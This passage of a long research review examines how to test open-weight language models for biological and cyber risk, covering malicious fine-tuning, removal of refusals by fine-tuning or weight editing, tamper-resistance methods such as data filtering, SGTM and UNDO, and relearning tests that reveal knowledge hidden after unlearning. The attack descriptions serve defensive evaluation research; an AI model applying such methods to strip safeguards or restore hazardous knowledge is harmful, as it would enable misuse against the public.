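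METR was not asked whether OpenAI should release the model. It could recommend only steps that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval of the published review. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request but states that its conclusions did not change.

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. The company described its decision as a holistic process based on test results, likely attackers and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* likewise criticizes AI developers in general for measuring safety privately against their own standards, with no obligation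 to publish the results.

The published account lets outsiders judge how hard OpenAI tried to raise M, but not how far below D the model finished. This is a serious weakness for a view that depends on comparing the two. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and the fine-tuned model was close to o3 in biology, so the gap may have been small.

### Marginal risk and the releases of 2026

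No danger threshold has been published, so much of the public case for releasing gpt-oss depends on its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned version with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly higher than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three on Gryphon Free Response. It was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

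The comparison favoured gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other three models. The same fine-tuning would probably have raised those models' scores, so the real margin is likely to be smaller than the measured one. A smaller margin supports the decision to release gpt-oss, but it also means that the other open models may already have been more dangerous than their scores suggested, and this study cannot show by how much.

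Developers that consider only marginal risk can also reach a dangerous model through a series of small increases. Suppose the danger level is 0.70, the best open model scores 0.50, and developers accept any release that raises the best score by no more than 0.03. If each release raises it by the full 0.03, every release is accepted and the seventh scores 0.71. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

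There is little public evidence of similar tests for open models released in 2026. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August 2026, and its model card (reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*) describes no test in which Meta trained the model to be more dangerous. Meta compared it with two models of similar size and the much larger Kimi K3 on six biology and chemistry tests. Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six, and Meta concluded that it was unlikely to make new threats possible. For cybersecurity, Meta inferred a rating of moderate risk or lower because Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same rating.

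Most of Meta's six tests use harmless questions, so refusals probably did not lower the scores much. But the tests measure the model as released, and two models with similar scores at release may improve by different amounts under further training. The results also show how marginal and absolute risk can differ. On a virology troubleshooting test, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% and Kimi K3 scored 48.0%. Wallace and colleagues report that human experts averaged 22% on the original version of that test. If Meta used a comparable version, Muse Glimmer adds nothing to what Kimi K3 already offers, and both are well above the average expert.

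A staged release would leave more time for worst-case testing. Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight Inkling models, proposes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, while helping defenders prepare. A developer following this plan could run the malicious fine-tuning test while the weights are still private.

### The gap between the original and the altered model

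Dombrowski and colleagues also measure an endpoint, but they remove safeguards without trying to teach the model anything. The safety gap is their name for the resulting rise in effective dangerous capability (accuracy × compliance rate). Since accuracy hardly changes, the gap is roughly

safety gap ≈ accuracy × (compliance after − compliance before)

Dombrowski and colleagues measured effective dangerous capability in Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. All the original Llama models scored below 0.05 except a 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often than the rest. After the researchers removed the safeguards, effective dangerous capability rose with model size, and the Qwen models followed the same pattern.

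The formula shows why the gap widens with model size. Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama model, which have accuracies of about 55% and 85%. The smaller model goes from 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.50, and the larger one from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. The safeguards fail equally in both models, but the larger one has a wider gap because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

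A developer that tested only the original models would therefore see almost no increase in danger with size. The measure may understate the contrast because it includes lucky guesses. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores zero, the gap in this example doubles from the smallest model to the largest, instead of growing by about half.

Dombrowski and colleagues also removed refusals by editing the weights directly, without training. Unlike fine-tuning, this barely changed the quality of written answers. Supporters of the maximum view can fairly point out that this attack involves no training steps, so counting them cannot measure resistance to it.

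The study covers only two families of models, both with ordinary safeguards. An attacker who used a browser and specialist training, as Wallace and colleagues did, could probably push these models beyond the study's endpoints.

### Objections and replies

A team can't try every method, so the highest score it finds is only a lower bound on M. If that score crosses the danger line, the team has shown that an attacker could cross it too, unless the result was a fluke. If the score stays below the line, another team might still get a higher score.

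Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may not have reached the model's highest capability. Their specialist training data were fairly small, they gave the model simple tools, and they did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Once both models had stopped refusing, they performed about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker may not gain much quickly by restoring the material. This evidence is suggestive, but the two models differ in other ways, and a test of half the material cannot show what the most hazardous documents would add.

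Repeated attempts can also raise the maximum without further training. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional security challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would risk being noticed. The same model's maximum therefore depends on the kind of attack.

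The best reply is that few attackers can match OpenAI's methods, so a result below the threshold still rules out much of the risk, though only from the kind of attacker the testers had in mind. METR notes that its review did not cover actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights. Even if the start-up meant no harm, a much weaker attacker could then start from its version.

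The result also weakens over time, because Wallace and colleagues used o3 to write some of their practice material, and an attacker today could use a stronger model to improve the same gpt-oss weights. A developer can allow for this by requiring M to be well below D at release. But to choose a sensible margin, it needs to know how quickly the measured maximum rises as methods improve, and a single test in August 2025 does not measure that rate.

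Crossing the line also does not show how much harm would follow. Steph Guerra, interviewed in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), reports that her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards of open models with near-frontier abilities. She also stresses that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and that it is very hard to test how much a model helps across that whole process. As with WMDP scores, a low maximum is therefore more informative than a high one.

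A pass-or-fail result also treats very different models alike. If the danger level is 0.70, a model that reaches 0.71 after an afternoon of training for $200 fails, and so does a model that needs months of work by specialists and $5 million to reach the same score. A third model that stops at 0.69 passes, even if it reaches that score in an afternoon.

Supporters of the maximum view would answer that the $5 million model is just as dangerous once somebody publishes it. That is convincing for removing refusals, since hobbyists do this cheaply and share the resulting models freely. It is less convincing for expensive training in dangerous biology, because a group that paid for such a model to cause harm would have good reason to keep it secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated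 attackers. If the altered model stays private, the danger depends on how many groups seeking to cause harm can afford the training, which the maximum score does not measure.

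## The view that slowing acquisition is itself protection

If the danger depends on how many hostile groups can afford the training, a safeguard that makes the training more expensive should reduce that danger. Most people who might misuse a model have limited means, and some will give up even if a richer group would still succeed. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

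The case for slowing acquisition is strongest when there are many potential attackers. Let N(c) be the number of groups willing and able to spend at least c on making a model dangerous. A safeguard that multiplies the cost by m reduces the number of capable groups from N(c) to N(mc). Nobody knows the shape of N, but small budgets are surely more common than large ones. Suppose the number of groups halves each time the cost doubles. A sevenfold increase in cost then excludes 86% of the groups, and a tenfold increase excludes 90%. A test of the highest reachable score would show no benefit, because the richest group can still reach that score.

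This calculation assumes that nobody who succeeds publishes the altered weights, and that attackers have no easier model to start from. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) raises the second problem for restrictions on access, noting that malicious actors can switch to an equally capable model if one is openly available. The protection therefore depends on which available model takes the least effort to bring to the danger level. Slowing acquisition helps most in a model that is more capable than any other open model, and very little when comparable models are unprotected.

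### From self-destructing models to tamper resistance

Henderson and colleagues were early advocates of protecting models by making harmful tasks harder to learn. They expected the weights of capable models to become public eventually, by release or by leak, and wanted a final safeguard in the weights themselves. They aimed for a model that stays useful for its intended tasks but is so hard to adapt to a harmful one that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They distinguished between raising the data requirement, so that the model needs more examples to learn the harmful task, and raising the compute requirement, so that training converges more slowly.

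The goal also limits what such a defence can achieve, because once training a new model is cheaper than altering the released one, making the released model harder to alter adds no protection.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring simulates an attacker's fine-tuning while the model is being trained and adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. In a small experiment, it largely prevented a BERT-style model (a small, early kind of language model) from learning to identify people's gender, without harming its ability to classify their professions. Simpler adversarial training, without the simulated fine-tuning, hindered the attacker much less.

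In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues applied the same idea to much larger language models with TAR, the method that came last in the TamperTest ranking. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run, and outside testers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a more recent method that acts on the training signal directly. Many language models contain gates that pass a number u through a smooth function called SiLU. Training corrects a gate's weights in proportion to the slope of SiLU at u. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10, so a gate with a strongly negative u hardly learns. To use this property, the developer first does a trial training run to identify the gates that matter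 for the forbidden capability. The developer then discards the trial weights and trains the original model to keep u below a negative threshold in those gates.

Sealing slows learning only through the sealed gates, so an attacker may still be able to train the model through the others. The choice of training algorithm could also matter. Adam rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, which might restore much of the learning speed that sealing removes.

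### Deep Ignorance

All these methods start with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge or could easily learn it. The best evidence that a developer can slow acquisition substantially comes from experiments in keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, published the *Deep Ignorance* experiments discussed earlier. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from general web text, and the last 50 billion, called the annealing stage, included more high-quality and specialised text.

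They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats, and flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the annealing stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the annealing stage it removed only the flagged documents that a classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, also judged unsafe. These were 4.96% of the documents in that stage. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

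Filtering caused no visible loss of general ability. On the stricter test, which scores each answer separately, the filtered models scored close to chance on knowledge of biological threats. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking. A developer that tested only the released models would have had little reason to prefer filtering, and would have preferred circuit breaking based on the multiple-choice scores.

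The models differed once O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each one on the biology documents, twice through the full set, about 305 million tokens in total. On both the multiple-choice test and the stricter one, the filtered models resisted this training better than the circuit-broken ones, including a version strengthened by training against simulated tampering with the model's internal activity. O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over defences added after pretraining.

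O'Brien and colleagues ran their test for up to 10,000 steps but did not tie resistance to a particular danger level, so that figure does not show how long a model takes to become dangerous. They also averaged the curves over four attacks, whereas a real attacker would keep the best result. Their unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio, so nobody knows whether the same filter would delay a much more capable model for as long.

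Filtering has worked less well elsewhere, as in the earlier comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini. Casper and colleagues suspect the details of the filter matter, but developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so the two results are hard to compare.

In the harmless fine-tuning described earlier, O'Brien and colleagues used the same settings as in the attack and changed only the text. This restored the circuit-broken models' knowledge but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. An attacker can therefore undo circuit breaking without any specialist data, and a company that fine-tunes the model on its own documents might undo it by accident. Filtered models do not gain that knowledge unless someone supplies it.

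But the filtered models could also use knowledge supplied in the prompt, without any training. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from using the abstract. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then gave it the abstract. Any delay measured in training steps therefore applies only to knowledge that a model must hold in its weights.

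### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering relies on classifiers to find the dangerous documents, and classifiers make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested selective gradient masking (SGTM), a method less sensitive to these mistakes. SGTM leaves the unwanted text in the training data but steers what the model learns from it into a small reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

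They tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to each other, and 64 of the 4,096 units that do most of the remaining processing. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the rest of the text could change every weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

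This works despite labelling errors because once training has begun to store biology knowledge in the reserved weights, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those same weights. In a separate experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the model learned about as much Spanish from them as it normally would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the total. If a data filter had missed those tokens, the model would have learned from all of them.

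Shilov and colleagues then measured an actual time to threshold by fine-tuning each Wikipedia model on equal parts biology and other text until its error on biology fell to that of a model trained on everything. They tested two data filters, a weak one that removed only biology and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a chosen subject.

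| Method | Steps to recover biology | Biology text used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million tokens |

SGTM therefore withstood seven times as many steps as RMU, but no more than strict filtering, which it outperformed only for the first 150 steps. Compared with strict filtering, SGTM preserves more knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as medicine, but it needs about 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge. Some of its resistance may have come from the model being slightly worse at everything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability. In the later stages, the SGTM model relearned biology at about the same pace as the weakly filtered one.

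Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. An attacker who needs 92 million tokens to restore a model's knowledge of biology has to supply about two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model was trained on. These models were close to the upper limit implied by Henderson and colleagues' goal, where altering a released model takes an attacker almost as much work as teaching it the subject from the beginning.

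Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. The model was far too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, so they measured prediction error instead. General biology also makes up a much larger share of Wikipedia than dangerous biology does of ordinary training data. They expect SGTM to fail, as filtering does, when the user puts the missing information in the prompt.

### Distillation after unlearning

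Many developers will want to protect a model they have already trained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) investigated why ordinary unlearning can be reversed so quickly in such models, and found a remedy that requires a lot of compute.

Lee and colleagues trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Any test of their answers would have found them equally poor at Korean. But when both were fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when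 the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

Since the outputs were the same, the difference in speed must have come from the starting weights. This suggests a practical use for distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. An ordinary unlearning method first suppresses the unwanted knowledge, and the resulting model then serves as the teacher for a new model that starts from random weights. The new model learns the teacher's useful behaviour but has never held the suppressed knowledge. This worked with three unlearning methods, though less well when the unlearning had already damaged the teacher.

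Distilling into a completely new model costs nearly as much as training one from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a partial version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model with random noise and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × noise

At α = 0 the weights stay as they were, and at α = β = 1 they are entirely random. More damage makes relearning slower but the repair more expensive. To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues compared performance on the unwanted skill after an attack:

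robustness = (UNDO − unlearning alone) / (data filtering − unlearning alone)

A value of 0 means UNDO added nothing, and 1 means it was as robust as perfect data filtering. At its strongest, UNDO scored close to 1 using 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain on filtered data. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

Lee and colleagues compared scores after fixed amounts of training, 40 and 500 steps, instead of timing the recovery, so they have no equivalent of SGTM's sevenfold figure. They ran their attack at ten learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, and reported whichever worked best for the attacker at each point.

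The results were weaker on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, to try to remove its knowledge of the biology and cybersecurity topics in WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning under seven kinds of attack, but the model's general knowledge fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They attribute the weaker results to the small amount of repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a much longer and more expensive run.

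These studies are also hard to compare because their attacks differ in length. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed ten earlier studies of models with at least a billion parameters and concluded that their own attack was the largest in steps, in distinct examples, and in steps multiplied by batch size. The attacks in the two smaller-scale studies were also much smaller than theirs.

| Study | Model size | Steps | Text on the removed subject |
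|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Korean | 100 million | 500 | about 8 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues, SGTM | 254 million | 350 | about 92 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | nearly 10,000 | about 305 million tokens |

Lee and colleagues trained for more steps than Shilov and colleagues did, but on less than a tenth as much relevant text. A model that still appears to lack the knowledge after 500 steps of Lee and colleagues' training might have recovered it completely in either of the other experiments.

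### Is data the real bottleneck?

O'Brien and colleagues themselves doubt that 10,000 steps is much of an obstacle. They argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing time.

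A simple breakdown of the attacker's costs shows why this matters:

total cost = skill and set-up + data + (price per step × number of steps)

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker spends $10,000 on skill and set-up, $10,000 on data and $100 on computing. A safeguard that multiplies the training steps by ten, but requires no new data, raises the total from $20,100 to $21,000. If the number of groups able to carry out the attack halves with each doubling of cost, this excludes only about 4% of them. A safeguard that also requires ten times as much data raises the total to $111,000 and excludes about 82%. Both safeguards would look identical on a plot of score against steps.

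Needing many times more training steps is therefore weak evidence of protection unless the extra steps need extra data. Two results support the data argument. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning on harmless text taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats, and restoring biology knowledge in the Wikipedia experiment took tens of millions of tokens of biology text.

It is much less certain that the data would be expensive. *Deep Ignorance* suggests, based on WMDP's cost of over $200,000, that an attacker's dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars. But the WMDP figure covers test questions as well as documents, and much of it probably went to experts who wrote and checked the questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. The documents used for the attack in *Deep Ignorance* include published biology papers, and researchers can apply for access to the whole collection. Casper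 and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear whether data is a meaningful barrier.

However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's documents are a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material. Assembling documents that teach truly dangerous methods might require rare expertise, and an attacker without it could not easily tell good instructions from bad ones. An attacker might ask another AI model to write the material, but this would mainly help someone who could extract it from a closed model a little at a time. Anyone with free access to a model that can write accurate instructions would have little reason to teach a filtered model the same thing.

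Experiments could settle part of this. In the *Deep Ignorance* attack, the number of steps and the amount of new text rose together during the first pass through the documents, and the second pass only repeated them. A clearer test would fine-tune copies of a filtered model for the same number of steps on 1%, 10% and all of the documents. If 1% raised the score almost as much as the full set, a shortage of documents would be only a minor obstacle for an attacker. If the score depended strongly on the number of distinct documents, an attacker could not make up for missing data with more compute.

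Researchers would also need to vary the quality of the text, comparing papers chosen by experts with papers found by a simple search and with text written by a model. To estimate the effort needed to overcome the barrier, they could ask teams with different levels of expertise to assemble a collection on a harmless but equally obscure subject, record the hours each team spends, and measure how much the model learns from each collection. O'Brien and colleagues say that how the effort put into a dataset relates to its effect on the model is not well understood, and they leave the question to future work.

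Even a favourable answer would apply only to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering cannot durably prevent tendencies such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, because these do not depend on precise facts from a few documents. They attacked models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these were not consistently harder to corrupt than the unfiltered versions. An attacker who only wants a model to stop refusing needs little data, so the need for data is barely an obstacle if the model already has the dangerous knowledge.

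## The view that speed shows what a model already knows

A model that hides dangerous knowledge can get the same failing score on a test as a model that never had it. On a third view, further training can distinguish the two. If a model regains a skill much faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time, the skill was probably in its weights all along. Proponents of this view treat a learning curve mainly as evidence about the current model, and only secondarily as a measure of how long an attacker would need.

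If a model has hidden knowledge, the developer should treat the model as having it even when the model scores no better than chance, because a small change to the weights may bring it out. An attacker has to supply the knowledge when the model lacks it.

### Savings and relearning time

The idea comes from psychology. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited for between 20 minutes and a month, and timed how long he took to learn each list again. He called the time he gained the savings:

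savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

If a list took 20 minutes to learn the first time and 12 minutes the second, the savings were 40%. After a month Ebbinghaus still saved about a fifth of the time, so the lists had left a trace in his memory even when he could no longer recite them.

Early unlearning researchers borrowed the method. Tarun and colleagues, in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (2023), measured relearn time, the amount of training an unlearned model needs to regain its accuracy on the forgotten data. But nobody can time a language model's first learning of a subject, because the relevant text lies scattered through months of pretraining. Chundawat and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (2023), compared the unlearned model with a second model instead, one trained from scratch without the data. They called the result the anamnesis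 index, after the Greek word for recollection:

relearning ratio = (steps the unlearned model needs) / (steps the control needs)

The unlearned model and a control that never saw the forgotten data both train on that data until their accuracy is within a stated distance of the original model's. The unlearned model's learning time is then divided by the control's. A ratio near 1 means that the two learn at about the same speed, and a ratio well below 1 suggests that the unlearned model kept some of what it had learned. One minus the ratio is Ebbinghaus's savings, with the control's learning time in place of the first learning time.

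In the Wikipedia experiment from the previous section, with the strictly filtered model as the control, the ratio is 1 for SGTM and 50/350, or about 0.14, for RMU. RMU therefore left enough knowledge in the weights to cut the training needed by 86%.

Censored runs give limits on the ratio. If the unlearned model recovers in 50 steps and the control has still not got there when the tester stops at 5,000, the ratio is below 0.01. (Relearning convergence delay, the area measure described earlier, needs a control for the same reason that relearn time does.)

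### Why the control decides the result

Suppose an unlearned model recovers within 50 steps, and 90% of models with hidden knowledge would do the same. If 60% of models without the knowledge would also recover that fast, the result raises the odds of hidden knowledge by a factor of 1.5. If only 1% of them would, it raises the odds by a factor of 90. A tester can estimate the rate for models without the knowledge only by training such models.

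The control also has to start from the same score as the unlearned model. Take two models that follow the simple curve from earlier, both with a final level of 0.80 and a time constant of 1,000 steps. The unlearned model starts at 0.45 and the control at 0.25. The first reaches 0.50 after about 154 steps and the second after about 606, a ratio of 0.25, although they learn at the same pace. If the tester counts each model's steps from when it reaches 0.45, the ratio is 1. The higher starting score does show that the unlearned model knows more, but an ordinary test before training already shows that.

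Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment came closest to an ideal comparison, because the unlearned model and the control gave nearly identical answers before relearning began. Few others can do the same with a large model, since a proper control costs about as much as the original training run. Most researchers have either used small models or looked for a substitute.

### Image generators that forget a digit or a face

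Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, could run real controls because their models were tiny. One had 0.6 million parameters and generated handwritten digits, having been trained on the standard MNIST collection. The other had 8.7 million and generated faces, having been trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They made the first model unlearn the digit 1 and the second unlearn male faces, using several methods, including their own, UNO. After five steps of UNO, the share of unwanted images was 0.00 for both models, so a test of the outputs would not have distinguished them.

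They then fine-tuned each model on 20 images of the forgotten kind for 50 steps, generated 128 images and counted how many were of that kind. They did the same with a control trained without the forgotten data, and divided the rise in the unlearned model's share of such images by the rise in the control's. The ratio compares amounts recovered, not times, so a figure above 1 indicates a hidden trace.

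On CelebA, all four unlearning methods scored between 1.33 and 1.53. On MNIST, five of the six methods scored between 0.26 and 0.32. The sixth, gradient ascent, which increases the model's error on the forgotten images, scored 0. But gradient ascent had also left the model producing unrecognisable images, so its perfect resistance was probably a result of damage to the model.

Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the face models still held the forgotten data and that the digit models had lost it. The first conclusion is fairly well supported. The published ratios are consistent with a rise of about 70 images out of 128 for the control and 95 for UNO. With those counts, UNO's ratio of 1.36 has a sampling error of about 0.13 from drawing 128 images, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. However, each figure comes from a single run, and a different set of 20 faces might change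 it. The same counts imply that about three-quarters of UNO's faces were male after the attack, against 29% from the original model, so the attack did much more than restore the original behaviour.

The second conclusion is weaker, because slow relearning is poorer evidence that knowledge is gone than fast relearning is that it remains. A model that had only lost the digit 1 should learn it about as fast as a model that had never seen it, and score about 1. Scores near 0.3 mean that the unlearned models were harder to teach than the control. Unlearning may have changed their weights in a way that makes this attack work badly, whether or not any trace of the digit survived.

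Relearning did detect something that membership inference, another common test, missed. Membership inference uses the size of the model's error on an image to predict whether the image was in the training data. On the faces, it did hardly better than chance, even with the original model, which had certainly trained on them.

### Training on something else

A tester without a control can instead train the model on text that contains nothing about the removed subject, so that the model cannot learn the subject from it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models treated with RMU on ten examples unrelated to the removed knowledge and recovered most of the hazardous capabilities. They got a similar result by removing particular directions from the models' internal activity. Because the ten examples contained no hazardous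 biology, the knowledge must have been in the weights already. This argument hardly depends on speed, and would be almost as strong if recovery had taken ten thousand unrelated examples.

O'Brien and colleagues used this design when they fine-tuned on encyclopaedia text, as described earlier, and they gave their filtered models the same text as a control.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained models on some of the unlearned facts to see whether others came back. If a model has unlearned a thousand birthdays, relearning 800 of them gives no clue to the other 200, so if those return too, the model had never lost them. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, report that Deeb and Roger could also undo the unlearning of business questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU by fine-tuning on unrelated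 subjects such as chemistry. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge remained, because a model with good general reasoning can work out some business answers without having studied business.

The amount of text needed to restore unlearned knowledge depends heavily on the kind of text. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied 100 unlearning requests in a row to Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model, to remove a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent reduced its accuracy on this material from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on three kinds of text: the forgotten material, material it was supposed to keep, and unrelated text.

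| Amount of text, relative to the forgotten material | Forgotten material | Material to keep | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Each entry is the model's accuracy on the forgotten material after relearning. A tester who stopped at 10% of the unrelated text, or who tried to elicit the knowledge without training, would have concluded that it was gone. Xu and colleagues tried rewording the questions, a jailbreak prompt, five worked examples in the prompt, and storing the weights at lower precision, and none of these raised accuracy above 0.03%.

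The last column looks like strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but it is hard to say how strong without a control. The unlearning had damaged much more than its target. Even at a slightly gentler setting, accuracy on the material to keep had fallen from 65.5% to 6.2%. Relearning on unrelated text therefore had to restore general language ability first, and a working language model would probably predict a fair share of any abstract or program, including ones it had never seen. A model trained without the forgotten material might score 50% or 60% on it, and only accuracy above that score would count as recovered memory.

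The first column has a different problem, because there the model was trained on the same material Xu and colleagues used to test it. In some other runs, its accuracy after relearning reached 83.8%, five points above the original model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning and then relearning strengthens the useful features. Whatever the reason, a model cannot recover more than it once had, so at least those five points came from new learning.

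Some of their models never recovered. With a learning rate several times higher, accuracy after relearning on all the forgotten material was 2.1%, and accuracy on the material to keep was 1.8%, so the model had broken. A more promising run used a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and rose only to 46.9% after relearning, while accuracy on the material to keep fell about seven points overall. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible" because they had relearned only on a limited amount of the material to keep. In their main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the forgotten material was enough to restore performance, but they did not report trying that in this run.

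### Why the wording of the training text matters

Models can recover forgotten material after fine-tuning on apparently irrelevant text. This has long puzzled researchers, who usually explained it by a shared topic between the text and the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues argue that shared wording matters more. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and a Llama 2 model that had learned all of it. They made the model unlearn ten of the authors, then tested whether it could still give their full names.

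They fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two sets of questions. The first covered the same ten authors but asked about other things, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test. The second set had a similarity to the test questions of 0.45 and the first 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many characters must be changed to turn one sentence into another.

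The second set brought back more names with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first set restored no forgotten names, however long the relearning lasted, while the second restored some within a few updates. This is surprising because only the first set contained the forgotten names (in answers about birthplaces, for example).

Yoon and colleagues explain the recovery by splitting each answer into a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. Unlearning suppressed the stock phrase more than the name. Once the model was trained to use the phrase for other authors, it produced the suppressed names again too.

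Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose creators had attributed the recovery of forgotten knowledge to the topic of the training text. BLUR compared training sets of different sizes after one pass through each, so models trained for more steps on the larger sets. Scores also rose and fell during training, and BLUR recorded only the final score. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In a test on forgotten Harry Potter trivia, training on meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as training on passages about Harry Potter.

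The recovery is still real. The authors are invented and a name counted only if the model gave it exactly, so the names must have been in the weights. But the timing is hard to interpret, because the same model, with the same hidden knowledge, can relearn almost at once or not at all depending on how the training text is worded. A relearning ratio is meaningful only if the unlearned model and the control train on the same text, and a slow result needs a second attempt with training text phrased like the test.

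The finding also suggests a defence. Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, so the method could no longer work by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 steps of this unlearning, fine-tuning on the similarly worded set did not restore the names. The unlearning may have erased the names or only hidden them better, and a comparison with a model that had never learned about the ten authors would help determine which.

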